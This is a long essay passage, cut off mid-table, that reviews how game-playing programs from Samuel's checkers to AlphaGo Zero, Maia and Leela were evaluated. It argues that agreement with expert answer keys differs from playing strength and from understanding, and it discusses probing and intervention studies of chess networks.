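Arthur Samuel's 1967 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes how his checkers program learned from about 250,000 positions in published master play. Most came from drawn games, and from won games he used only the winner's moves. In each position, the program scored the legal moves, compared its ranking with the master's move, and adjusted its evaluation function. It then played the master's move, even if it had ranked another move higher, and went on to the next position.

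Samuel measured progress by counting the alternatives to the book move. L is the number of alternatives, over all positions, that the program scored lower than the book move, and H is the number it scored at least as high. The coefficient is

C = (L − H) / (L + H).

Suppose two programs take a test of three positions, each with seven legal moves, so the book move always has six alternatives. A program's agreement score is 1 if it always ranks the book move first, −1 if it always ranks it last, and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the book.

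| Position | Program A ranks the book move | L | H | Program B ranks the book move | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 6 | 0 | third | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | third | 4 | 2 | third | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | fifth | 2 | 4 | third | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | 6 | | 12 | 6 |

Both programs have C = (12 − 6) / 18 = 0.33, but A has an agreement rate of one in three, while B never chooses the book move. The coefficient measures how near the top a program ranks the expert's move on average, so Samuel could use it to detect progress long before the program chose that move.

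Samuel compared two kinds of evaluation function with the same 27 features. A weighted sum of the features stopped improving at 0.26, after about 50,000 moves. The other kind used what he called signature tables, which store a value for each combination of several features, so the worth of one feature can depend on the others. It reached 0.48 after about 175,000 moves. At these values, the program scored 37 percent of the alternatives at least as high as the book move when it used the weighted sum, and 26 percent when it used the tables.

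On 895 test moves, the version with tables ranked the book move first 38 percent of the time. Guessing would pick the book move 17 percent of the time, since a typical position has about six legal moves. In another 26 percent of cases, exactly one alternative scored as high as the book move or higher. Because checkers positions often have two equally good moves, Samuel added the two figures and estimated that the program would make an acceptable move 64 percent of the time without looking ahead. This estimate is generous, because some of those alternatives were surely worse than the book move.

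Looking ahead made the program choose the book's move much more often, but it was still weaker than the masters it learned from. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail against an earlier version, though he drew a hurried game over the board. At that level, anything that improved the program's play was likely to bring its moves closer to the masters' moves.

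Samuel knew that a book move might be one of several good ones, or a mistake. He expected the program to learn anyway if the books were usually right, because it made small adjustments over a great many positions and the errors would have little effect. Making a test longer doesn't reduce the effect of errors in the same way. If 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect player still loses 5 percent of the points.

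Chess researchers also used whole grandmaster games as tests and counted the move played as correct. Lang and Smith objected that many positions in such games have more than one correct move, and that the method presumably can't measure a player stronger than the grandmasters who played the games. In 1993 few programs were strong enough for the second objection to matter much, but today it applies to every leading engine.

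### Expert examples and self-play in backgammon

Agreement with an expert can be a poor measure of playing strength, even in a program weaker than the expert who taught it. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on 3,202 positions in which Tesauro, a strong player, had scored some of the possible plays. They then counted how often each network's top choice matched the expert's in 1,000 other positions and had the networks play Gammontool, a conventional program from Sun Microsystems.

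| Network | Agreement with the expert | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 54.0% | 59% |
| One layer of hidden units, half the training positions | 51.8% | 58% |
| Gammontool's features as input | 49.3% | 54% |
| No random noise in training | 49.9% | 45% |
| Raw board only | 48.8% | 41% |

The best network led in both agreement and games won. But two networks lower in the table, one with Gammontool's features and one with only the raw board, differed by half a point in agreement and by 13 points in games won. The margins of error on games won were 3 and 2 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap.

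An agreement rate counts every miss equally, but some misses do far more damage in a game than others. A later network beat Tesauro by 11 games to 9, but it made serious blunders in nine of the games. Tesauro and Sejnowski thought it had been extremely lucky and would win only 35 to 40 percent of the games in a longer series. They also noticed that a network trained on positions from ordinary play "overlearned" the common principles and missed the rare ones. A test drawn from ordinary play would overstate such a network's ability.

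Tesauro then built Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. His next program, TD-Gammon, used no expert examples. As Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the network started by playing randomly against itself. After each move, the learning rule shifted the network's estimate of the result toward its estimate for the next position. At the end of the game, the rule shifted the estimate toward the actual result. With only the raw board as input, a network trained on 200,000 games played about as well as Neurogammon.

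Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, which encoded expert concepts, and the new versions of TD-Gammon far surpassed Neurogammon. These versions used human knowledge, but they weren't trained on human moves. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, who had once criticized BKG's plays, wrote that TD-Gammon's positional judgment was far better than his own.

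TD-Gammon also changed what experts considered correct. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a man from the 6 point to the 5 point, risking a hit for a chance to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon moved a man from the 24 point to the 23 point instead. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout by TD-Gammon, a simulation of the kind Berliner had run with BKG, repeated thousands of times for each candidate move. The rollout favored TD-Gammon's move. A few leading players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournament play.

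The same TD-Gammon moves on these rolls would have counted as wrong under an answer key from 1990 and right under one from 1995.

Even unanimous experts can be wrong about a particular play. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled double four and made what looked like the obvious play, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon moved two of the men differently, and in its rollout that play scored nearly a tenth of a point better. De Groot's standard for a good move, agreement among experts, probably favored the weaker play here.

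### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest evidence that agreement with experts differs from playing strength comes from the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks with the same design. One learned to predict expert moves from a collection of human games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. The paper measures how often each network gave its highest probability to the move a professional had played.

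The human-trained network predicted the professionals' moves better than the self-taught one. But when each network guided a search, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. The two networks had the same design, so the difference must have come from what they learned. After 72 hours, the self-taught player won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

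A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 in a tournament among programs. AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method plus human games and hand-designed inputs, reached 4,858. The 327-point gap predicts a score of about 87 percent for the stronger program, and AlphaGo Zero won their match by 89 games to 11.

Silver and colleagues also saw agreement and playing strength diverge when they replaced two separate networks, one for choosing moves and one for predicting the winner, with a single network that did both. The change slightly lowered the program's agreement with professionals but raised its playing strength by around 600 Elo points, enough to give it an expected score of 97 percent against an opponent it had previously matched.

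AlphaGo Zero's corner play shows how agreement with professionals could rise and then fall during training. About ten hours in, the program favored a weak corner move. At 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals often play. Later it discovered a new variation and preferred that. In positions from this sequence, the program would have scored higher against an answer key based on professional play at 47 hours than at the end of training, although it was stronger at the end.

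Silver (2016) described the same change of aim in the original AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then trained to win instead of "maximizing predictive accuracy". DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero was more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. That is probably part of the reason, but a program can learn from human examples and still surpass people. AlphaGo Master learned from them and beat top professionals 60–0 in online games.

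### Programs built to match people

Some programs are meant to agree with people even when people are wrong. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The paper tested the networks on roughly 500,000 positions per band, leaving out opening moves that players might have memorized and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

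Stockfish matched the human move in 33 to 41 percent of positions, and the best version of Leela Chess Zero in 46 percent. Maia reached 52.9 percent. Each Maia network did best on players near the level it had learned from, and Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did. Making Stockfish's search shallower did not make it a better model of weak players. It matched people more often when searching one ply than five, but less often than when searching fifteen. Versions searching 11, 13 and 15 plies had almost the same agreement rate, although they differed considerably in strength.

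A small amount of search lowered Maia's agreement with human players by 5 to 10 percentage points, whereas search raised agreement in Samuel's program. Samuel's program was meant to match players stronger than itself, and search helped it find their moves. Maia was meant to match amateurs, and search led it to better moves that they had missed. But the effect depends on the kind of search, since Allie, a later program, matched people slightly more often with a search designed for that purpose.

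The rates have risen slowly since. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several programs on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games:

| Program | Agreement with the human move |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

When Monroe and colleagues trained the design behind Maia-3 on engine games instead of human ones, it also added more than 100 Elo points to Leela. So the same kind of network can become a better imitator of amateurs or a stronger player, depending on the moves it learns to predict.

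Dziwniel and Lu (2026) made the latest improvement, in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, by giving a network of the Maia-3 type each player's remaining time. On games from May 2026, selected by Maia-3's rules, the network matched 57.88 percent of players' moves, compared with 57.46 percent for Maia-3. When they included fast games and time scrambles, the figures were 56.79 and 55.45 percent.

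Dziwniel and Lu also checked whether a smaller version of the network blundered as often as people do. In positions where the player had less than 5 percent of the original time left, people blundered 11.6 percent of the time and the network 11.4 percent. When they kept the same boards but changed the clock information to show plenty of time, the network's blunder rate fell to 9.0 percent. A network given no clock information blundered in 9.5 percent of these positions. Dziwniel and Lu rightly count a blunder rate below the human rate as an error in a model of people, though it would be an improvement in a program meant to play well.

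People can use such programs as practice opponents that feel human, and coaching tools can show learners the moves that players at their level tend to make. Move predictors can also help detect cheating by flagging play that is too strong for a person. Dziwniel and Lu have not yet tested whether people find their network more human. For Go, KataGo includes a similar network that predicts the moves of players of a given strength and era, according to *Matilda* (2026).

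An agreement rate of 58 percent is better than it may sound, because no program could reach 100. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same amateur won't always choose the same move in the same position. Suppose that players of a certain rating choose one move 60 percent of the time, another 30 percent and a third 10 percent. Even a program that predicts these proportions exactly can match at most 60 percent of their choices, by always naming the most popular move. Nobody knows how close current programs are to the actual limit.

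A program can also get better at imitating a player without much change in its agreement rate. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that training Maia-2 further on the games of particular players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5 percent, and concludes that accuracy is a limited measure of a player's style. A program could play a rare move exactly as often as the player does and still fail to match the player nearly every time the player chooses it.

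Maia's agreement with human players is evidence that it responds to whatever leads people to choose their moves. This may include the features that make a good move good, but a program that predicts a blunder must be responding to something else, such as a capture that looks tempting. A high rate of agreement with amateurs is therefore weak evidence of functional understanding unless the tester separates the good moves from the bad ones.

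### Errors in the answer key

An answer key written by experts contains some of their mistakes. Berliner came across such errors in the problems he used for BKG. *Where Magriel erred*, last updated in 2008, lists 29 errors, two of them about doubling, in Paul Magriel's *Backgammon* (1976), which many players call the bible of the game.

Most of these errors matter in play. Among the 27 with a single figure for the loss, the median is about 0.11 points per game, and the largest is 0.39. Robertie estimated that the first version of TD-Gammon would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against the world's best players, so a typical error on the list loses about half as much as that program would lose in an average game against them.

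The two smallest corrections, 0.016 and 0.032 points, could be due to the dice unless the program corrected for lucky rolls. The list relies on rollouts of 1,296 games each. If results typically differ from the average by about one point, each rollout has a standard error of 1/√1296, or 0.028 points, and the difference between two plays has a standard error of about 0.04 points, which is larger than either correction. According to the list, stronger software may change some of its verdicts.

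Wrong answers in the key limit a good player's score. Suppose that a test has 100 positions with one best move each, and that the key is wrong in ten of them. A perfect player scores 90, because it chooses a better move than the key's in those ten. Suppose that two other programs take the same test. One is a strong program that finds the best move in 95 positions, and the other is an imitator that learned from the same books as the person who wrote the key.

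| Player | Points where the key is right (of 90) | Points where the key is wrong (of 10) | Score | Best moves actually found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 90 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Strong program | 86 | 0 | 86 | 95 |
| Imitator | 81 | 8 | 89 | 83 at most |

The imitator outscores the strong program by three points although it finds at least 12 fewer best moves. It also scores within a point of the perfect player. Someone who saw only the scores would wrongly rank the imitator above the strong program, and adding more positions of the same kind would only make that ranking look more certain.

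Wrong answers in the key do more harm if they are mostly in hard positions, which seems likely because those are where experts go wrong. If all ten are among the 30 hardest positions, a perfect player can score at most 20 out of 30 on them. The key is then least reliable in the positions a tester most needs for comparing strong programs, since those are usually where the programs differ.

Alternative solutions further lower the score a perfect player can expect. If the key is right in 90 positions but omits an equally good second move in 20 of them, a perfect player that chooses between the two moves at random will score 80 on average. This problem is common even in carefully checked tests. Lang and Smith report that computer testing had uncovered 24 alternative solutions and one wrong answer among the 300 positions of *Win at Chess*, though most of the alternatives were not serious.

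Lang and Smith hoped to find errors in their answer key by collecting results from many programs. If several strong programs choose the same alternative to the listed move, the tester has a good reason to recheck it. But this only exposes errors that the programs don't share, because a program that makes the same mistake as the key gets a point, and nobody has a reason to check the answer.

### An engine as the answer key

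A tester can instead let an engine choose the answers. If the engine is much stronger than the experts, this clearly improves a test of playing strength, because the engine will make fewer mistakes. But strong engines often disagree with each other. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often pairs of programs chose the same move in positions from amateur games. In the table below, two of the engines serve as answer keys. The numbers after Leela come from its internal rating scale, and those after Maia are the ratings of the players it learned from.

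| Program | Agreement with Stockfish at 15 plies | Agreement with Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish at 15 plies | 100% | 47% |
| Stockfish at 11 plies | 69% | 47% |
| Stockfish at 1 ply | 45% | 47% |
| Leela 3200 | 47% | 100% |
| Leela 2700 | 40% | 62% |
| Maia 1900 | 46% | 63% |

When Leela's moves are the answer key, Stockfish matches 47 percent of them whether it searches 15 plies or one. Maia, which predicts the moves of amateurs, matches 63 percent. When Stockfish's moves are the key, Leela 3200 barely outscores the one-ply version of Stockfish. These rates measure how similar two programs are more than how well they play. Maia's network has the same basic design as Leela's, which may be part of the reason they agree so often. Scores on the rekeyed Strategic Test Suite also measure similarity more than playing strength.

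Most of these disagreements probably aren't serious errors by either engine, because many positions have several moves of nearly equal value. A tester can allow for this by measuring how much each move loses compared with the engine's best one. An equally good move then counts as no loss, and a blunder counts as a larger loss than a slight inaccuracy. Dziwniel and Lu used this method with Stockfish and found that the average loss in people's play rose from 60 hundredths of a pawn with plenty of time to 136 in severe time trouble. The same method would have helped to explain why Tesauro's early networks could agree with him at similar rates but win such different numbers of games.

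The method still depends on how accurately the engine evaluates positions. Tesauro found that TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but that the errors mostly canceled when it compared similar positions. They may not cancel when one of the positions is a chess fortress. If an engine scores the fortress five pawns too low, it will count the move that secures the draw as a five-pawn mistake.

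Rollouts rely less on a single evaluation, because the program plays every game to its end. Tesauro reports that even rollouts by intermediate programs were reliable for most ordinary backgammon plays, though less so for doubling decisions. But, as Berliner noted, rollouts are unreliable in positions that the program plays badly. When TD-Gammon's rollout supports TD-Gammon's own move, it is not independent evidence for that move. The tournament successes of players who adopted the new opening were valuable because they provided more independent evidence, as a rollout by an unrelated program would.

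A program can also learn to imitate an engine's moves. Monroe and colleagues trained a network called Leela-CF on moves that Leela had chosen with search. Leela-CF solved 93.5 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles without searching. If it were scored against Leela's moves, its agreement rate would partly measure how well it had learned to copy Leela. Testers therefore could not rule out imitation just by using Leela's moves as the answer key instead of human experts' moves.

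A complete table like Thompson's for queen against rook supplies answers that don't depend on anyone's judgment. If the tester accepts every move the table shows to be best, a perfect player scores 100 percent. Thompson's program would also score 100 percent, by looking up each move.

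## What happens inside a network that gives expert answers without search?

Thompson's table for queen against rook and a player who works out every move of that ending would both play perfectly, so someone who saw only the moves could not tell them apart. The same difficulty arises with neural networks that choose a move without search, like the one that recognized a fortress. Such a network may respond to the feature that makes a move right, or to some other feature that usually accompanies it. It may also do something like search internally. To find out which, researchers can record every number the network computes in choosing its move, and change any of those numbers to see what happens.

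### Reading a feature and changing it

A network of this kind takes in a position as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer gives a probability for each legal move. The numbers computed by the earlier layers are the network's internal activity. A probe is a small model that researchers train to detect a feature of the position, such as a shut-in bishop, from this activity. In an intervention, researchers change part of the activity while the network is computing its move and check whether the move changes.

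A network can carry information that it never uses. Suppose that one internal number, a, is 1 when a pawn push to d6 would shut in Black's bishop and 0 when it wouldn't. Another number, b, counts how far the pawn has advanced, and the network scores the push as 2b. A probe can read the value of a perfectly, but that doesn't show that the network pushes the pawn because of the bishop. To find out which number the network uses, a tester has to change each one and see whether the score changes, which here happens only with b.

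A single intervention can also mislead. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a language model to choose chess moves after a few "latent thoughts", which are lists of numbers that take the place of written reasoning. When Kshirsagar replaced these with the same fixed list in every position, or with random noise of similar size, the model's performance didn't change. The contents of the thoughts apparently made no difference, although researchers often assume that a model uses them as a scratchpad. But when Kshirsagar set them all to zero, the share of legal moves fell from about 61 percent to 9 percent. Someone who had tried only zeros might have concluded that the model was using the contents of the thoughts, when the zeros had probably just disrupted it.

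### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human chess concepts in its network can't have come from imitating people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for such concepts. They took formulas for material, king safety, mobility and other concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 more themselves. They calculated each concept's value in up to 100,000 positions from human games, then trained probes to predict these values from each layer of the network at many stages of its training.

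Each probe was little more than a weighted sum of the network's activity, so it could do hardly any chess analysis. McGrath and colleagues also tried to read the concepts from the raw board and from an untrained network. If a concept could be read from the trained network but not from either of these, training must have made the information easier to read.

The probes detected many concepts poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that point in training, their accuracy rose steeply over about the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then leveled off. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of the game's result from a few concepts. Material had detectable weight in the prediction after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had detectable weight only after 8,000, and their weight grew substantially only from 32,000 on.

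The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of material, and the version from 32,000 steps, which won all 100 games between the two, had a solid one. He saw the next improvement mainly in king safety. His account matches the order the probes suggested, which is good evidence that the probes had detected something connected with how AlphaZero played.

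The evidence is still only correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. A concept can predict the network's evaluation because it tends to accompany whatever the network uses. For example, probes could detect Stockfish's "imbalance" term in early layers but not in the last shared layer, and the term had almost no weight in predicting the evaluation. A researcher who had probed only the early layers would have found a concept that AlphaZero apparently used little.

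A probe's score is also a kind of agreement rate, because it measures how well the network's activity matches a human formula. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activity eventually matched Stockfish's formula for threats less well. The network may have come to use threats less, but it may equally have developed a better measure of them than Stockfish's.

Networks with similar concepts can still choose different moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reported that concepts developed remarkably consistently across two training runs. But in one position from the Ruy Lopez opening, where many experts consider two replies equally good, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of at least 85 percent, and the remaining two gave the other at least 88 percent. If an answer key listed only one of these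 replies, half the runs would get the position wrong.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, drew a much stronger conclusion from probes alone, that another network that plays without search relies on memorized patterns instead of understanding concepts. They used positions from the Strategic Test Suite, labeled by theme. Their best probes identified some themes with about 85 percent accuracy in early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. Accuracy also fell, from 84 to 72 percent for knight outposts, on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

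These results don't establish that. The last layers have to produce a move, and information about an outpost may already have influenced the choice of move by then. The lower accuracy on Chess960 could be a failure of the probes, which were trained only on standard chess. To find out whether the network uses outposts, Lomasov and colleagues would have had to remove the information about them and check whether the network still chose the same moves.

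### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that people lacked. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with an inferior line from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

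v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along the inferior one. The weights pick out something that the preferred line has more of. Other positions are examples of the same concept if their own preferred and inferior lines satisfy the same condition.

Many candidates found in this way are familiar ideas or apply to a single position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues first took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which eliminated 27.1 percent of the remainder. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain after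 both steps.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no explanations, and only AlphaZero's move counted as correct.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
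|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because with three concepts unchanged and two worse, it can't be much below 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero. It is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the reported standard error were correct.

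It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues admit that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero makes this more plausible. Training on a concept's examples improved its play in that concept's positions, but also improved its play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so the examples evidently taught something general as well. Schut and colleagues should have given the grandmasters some puzzles on concepts they hadn't studied, to show how much of their gain was general.

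One puzzle suggests a more precise test. AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. The grandmaster would have played the bishop to e3 at once. The detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it appears to waste time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved to h6. Testing a player on pairs of positions that differ only in that pawn would show whether it understands why the sacrifice works or has just learned to expect spectacular sacrifices.

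The grandmasters' gains show that the examples of a concept probably have something in common that a strong player can learn, but they don't show that AlphaZero uses the concept. To link the concept to AlphaZero's choice of move, researchers would have to change the network's activity along v and see whether it still chose the same move.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, intervened in this way on a network from Leela Chess Zero. They switched off Leela's search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a white rook mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, something in it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 while it is still choosing the knight move, and disturbing that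 representation should make the knight move less likely.

Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues knew where to look. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. Then they reran it on the original puzzle, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They chose alterations that changed the strong network's preference but hardly affected a weaker network, because a simple rule of thumb would probably overlook such a change.

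They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Replacing the numbers for the square of White's second move, such as h4, in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the 61 squares that weren't directly involved averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce it from 50 percent to 37 percent.

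Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers of the same type to zero had much less effect. These results show that the network uses information about White's second move. A probe could also read the square of that move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in an untrained network, which shows that the information is present.

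This doesn't mean that the network looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. Many of the puzzles they kept involve sacrifices, and the effects were smaller where the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as White's first move. The experiments also followed only one line at a time, so they didn't test whether the network compares lines, which search involves.

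### How much of the network's skill is calculation?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that the network might instead have learned patterns that span several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would have to include the rook's access to h4, so h4 would matter even if the network did no step-by-step calculation. Unusual positions could help distinguish the two explanations, since a general method should still work there and a stock of patterns may not.

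To test this, p.b. turned to composed chess problems, which are usually hard to guess and unlike ordinary games. Of these, 1,895 had exactly one winning move, and the network chose it in slightly more than half. If it had found the moves by calculating, longer mates should have been harder, but overall it solved them more often than short ones. A player who sees a forced mate should be sure of winning, but the network's estimated chance of winning a mating problem was only about 40 percent when it chose the right move and about 30 percent when it didn't. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell almost to zero even in problems the network had solved.

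The network chose the right moves but gave the wrong scores, as earlier programs did in fortresses. This is good evidence that it had not found most of these mates. From this, p.b. concluded that calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's skill at puzzles, but allowed that it might sometimes contribute.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that the network often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural. The original experiment guarded against this by using only puzzles in which the weaker network gave the right move a probability below 5 percent and Leela's network gave it more than 50 percent. But Jenner also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength.

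By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. disagreed about little that an experiment could settle. For instance, p.b. suggested training the network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, because a general method of looking ahead should adapt to them quickly. Jenner also expected the network to learn them faster than a new network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition. The interventions are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some tactical puzzles, and p.b.'s results don't contradict this. Neither set of results shows how much of the network's overall strength comes from looking ahead.

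Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the look-ahead is more general than a set of separate patterns. The component that carries information back from White's second move also carries it back from the third, and it responds to similar arrangements of squares whether they come early or late in a line. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh ply, where they were weak.

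Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was divided between two good lines. Disturbing the square of the first move in one line made the network more likely to choose the other line, and disturbing the square of the second move often did too. This comes closer to search, since a later move in one line affects the choice between the two. But Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may not be sharp, because a pattern that includes future moves and applies at several depths does part of what a search does.

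### Right moves that the network discards

Internal evidence can also show that a wrong answer understates what a network can do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose another, usually quieter, move at the final layer. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

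Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working. In 97 percent of cases, the network also estimated a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. They suspected that late layers favored safe play too strongly, so they changed the activity in one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way.

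The same change doesn't help on every puzzle. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. A preference for safety is probably sensible in most games, and puzzles contain unusually many sacrifices. Still, scoring against an answer key would give zero both to a network that had computed the solution and discarded it and to one that had never found it.

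In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network in a position where White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A black rook on f7 would defend the pawn if a black knight on g7 weren't in the way. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 percent and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8 percent.

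Lin and colleagues found an internal feature that marks squares defended by the enemy rook. When they made it mark h7 as well, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 percent. So the network was responding to part of the reason why the capture is mate. But when they removed White's pawn from g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability rose to 91.7 percent. Leaving that pawn on the board but suppressing the feature that detects it had almost the same effect.

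A player who understood the mate would not let the pawn on g2 affect the decision, so the network had only part of the functional understanding that the position requires. Comparing its move with an answer key would have shown only that the move was wrong, not that the network had this partial understanding. If the pawn had been absent from the start, the move would have matched the key, and nobody would have noticed how much the network's choice depended on an irrelevant pawn.

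### What internal evidence can establish

Berliner could isolate BKG's knowledge by leaving out search, because he had written the evaluation function and knew what it contained. Leela's network can look ahead to some extent even with search switched off, so removing search doesn't isolate its knowledge in the same way. Choosing the right move without explicit search therefore doesn't show that the program understands it.

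Looking ahead doesn't show that a program lacks knowledge, either. Leela's network has components that carry information from one square to another the way a knight, bishop or rook would move. Jenner and colleagues took the components for the piece making White's second move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square the piece would reach. The log odds of the right move then fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. The network was using knowledge of how pieces move to work out what a future move would achieve.

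To get the best internal evidence of functional understanding, researchers would find the feature that makes a move right, then show that removing it makes the network stop choosing the move and that irrelevant changes make little difference. They would repeat this in many positions that look different but share the feature. Paired positions test much the same thing from outside, but moving a piece often changes several features at once, while an intervention can sometimes change just one. However, researchers can intervene only on features they have found, and a network may spread one feature over many layers or use a concept that nobody has named.

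Even a complete account of how each number in the network affects the move would leave open whether the network consciously understands anything. Searle and Dennett could accept every detail of it and still disagree on that question.

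## Does agreement survive unfamiliar positions and requests for reasons?

Functional understanding can also be tested without access to a program's internals. A program that understands a move in this sense should do well in positions unlike those it learned from. If it produces text, as language models do, it should also be able to name a feature that separates good continuations from bad ones. Programs with impressive records have done badly on both tests.

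### A small model with a high score

Since 2023, several research groups have trained language models on chess material and presented the models' puzzle scores as evidence that they understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, challenged this claim by building KinGPT, a model that could learn little besides puzzles. KinGPT has 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned only from positions, written as strings of characters, each followed by the best move. Tang trained three versions and compared them with ChessGPT, which has three billion parameters and learned from games, puzzles, annotations and chess websites.

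The test used 300 puzzles in which one side can force mate in one, two or three moves. A mate in three has three positions to solve, so the puzzles contain 600 positions in all. Any move that still forced mate in the required number of moves counted as correct.

| Model | Chess positions in training | Right moves | Puzzles fully solved | Legal moves |
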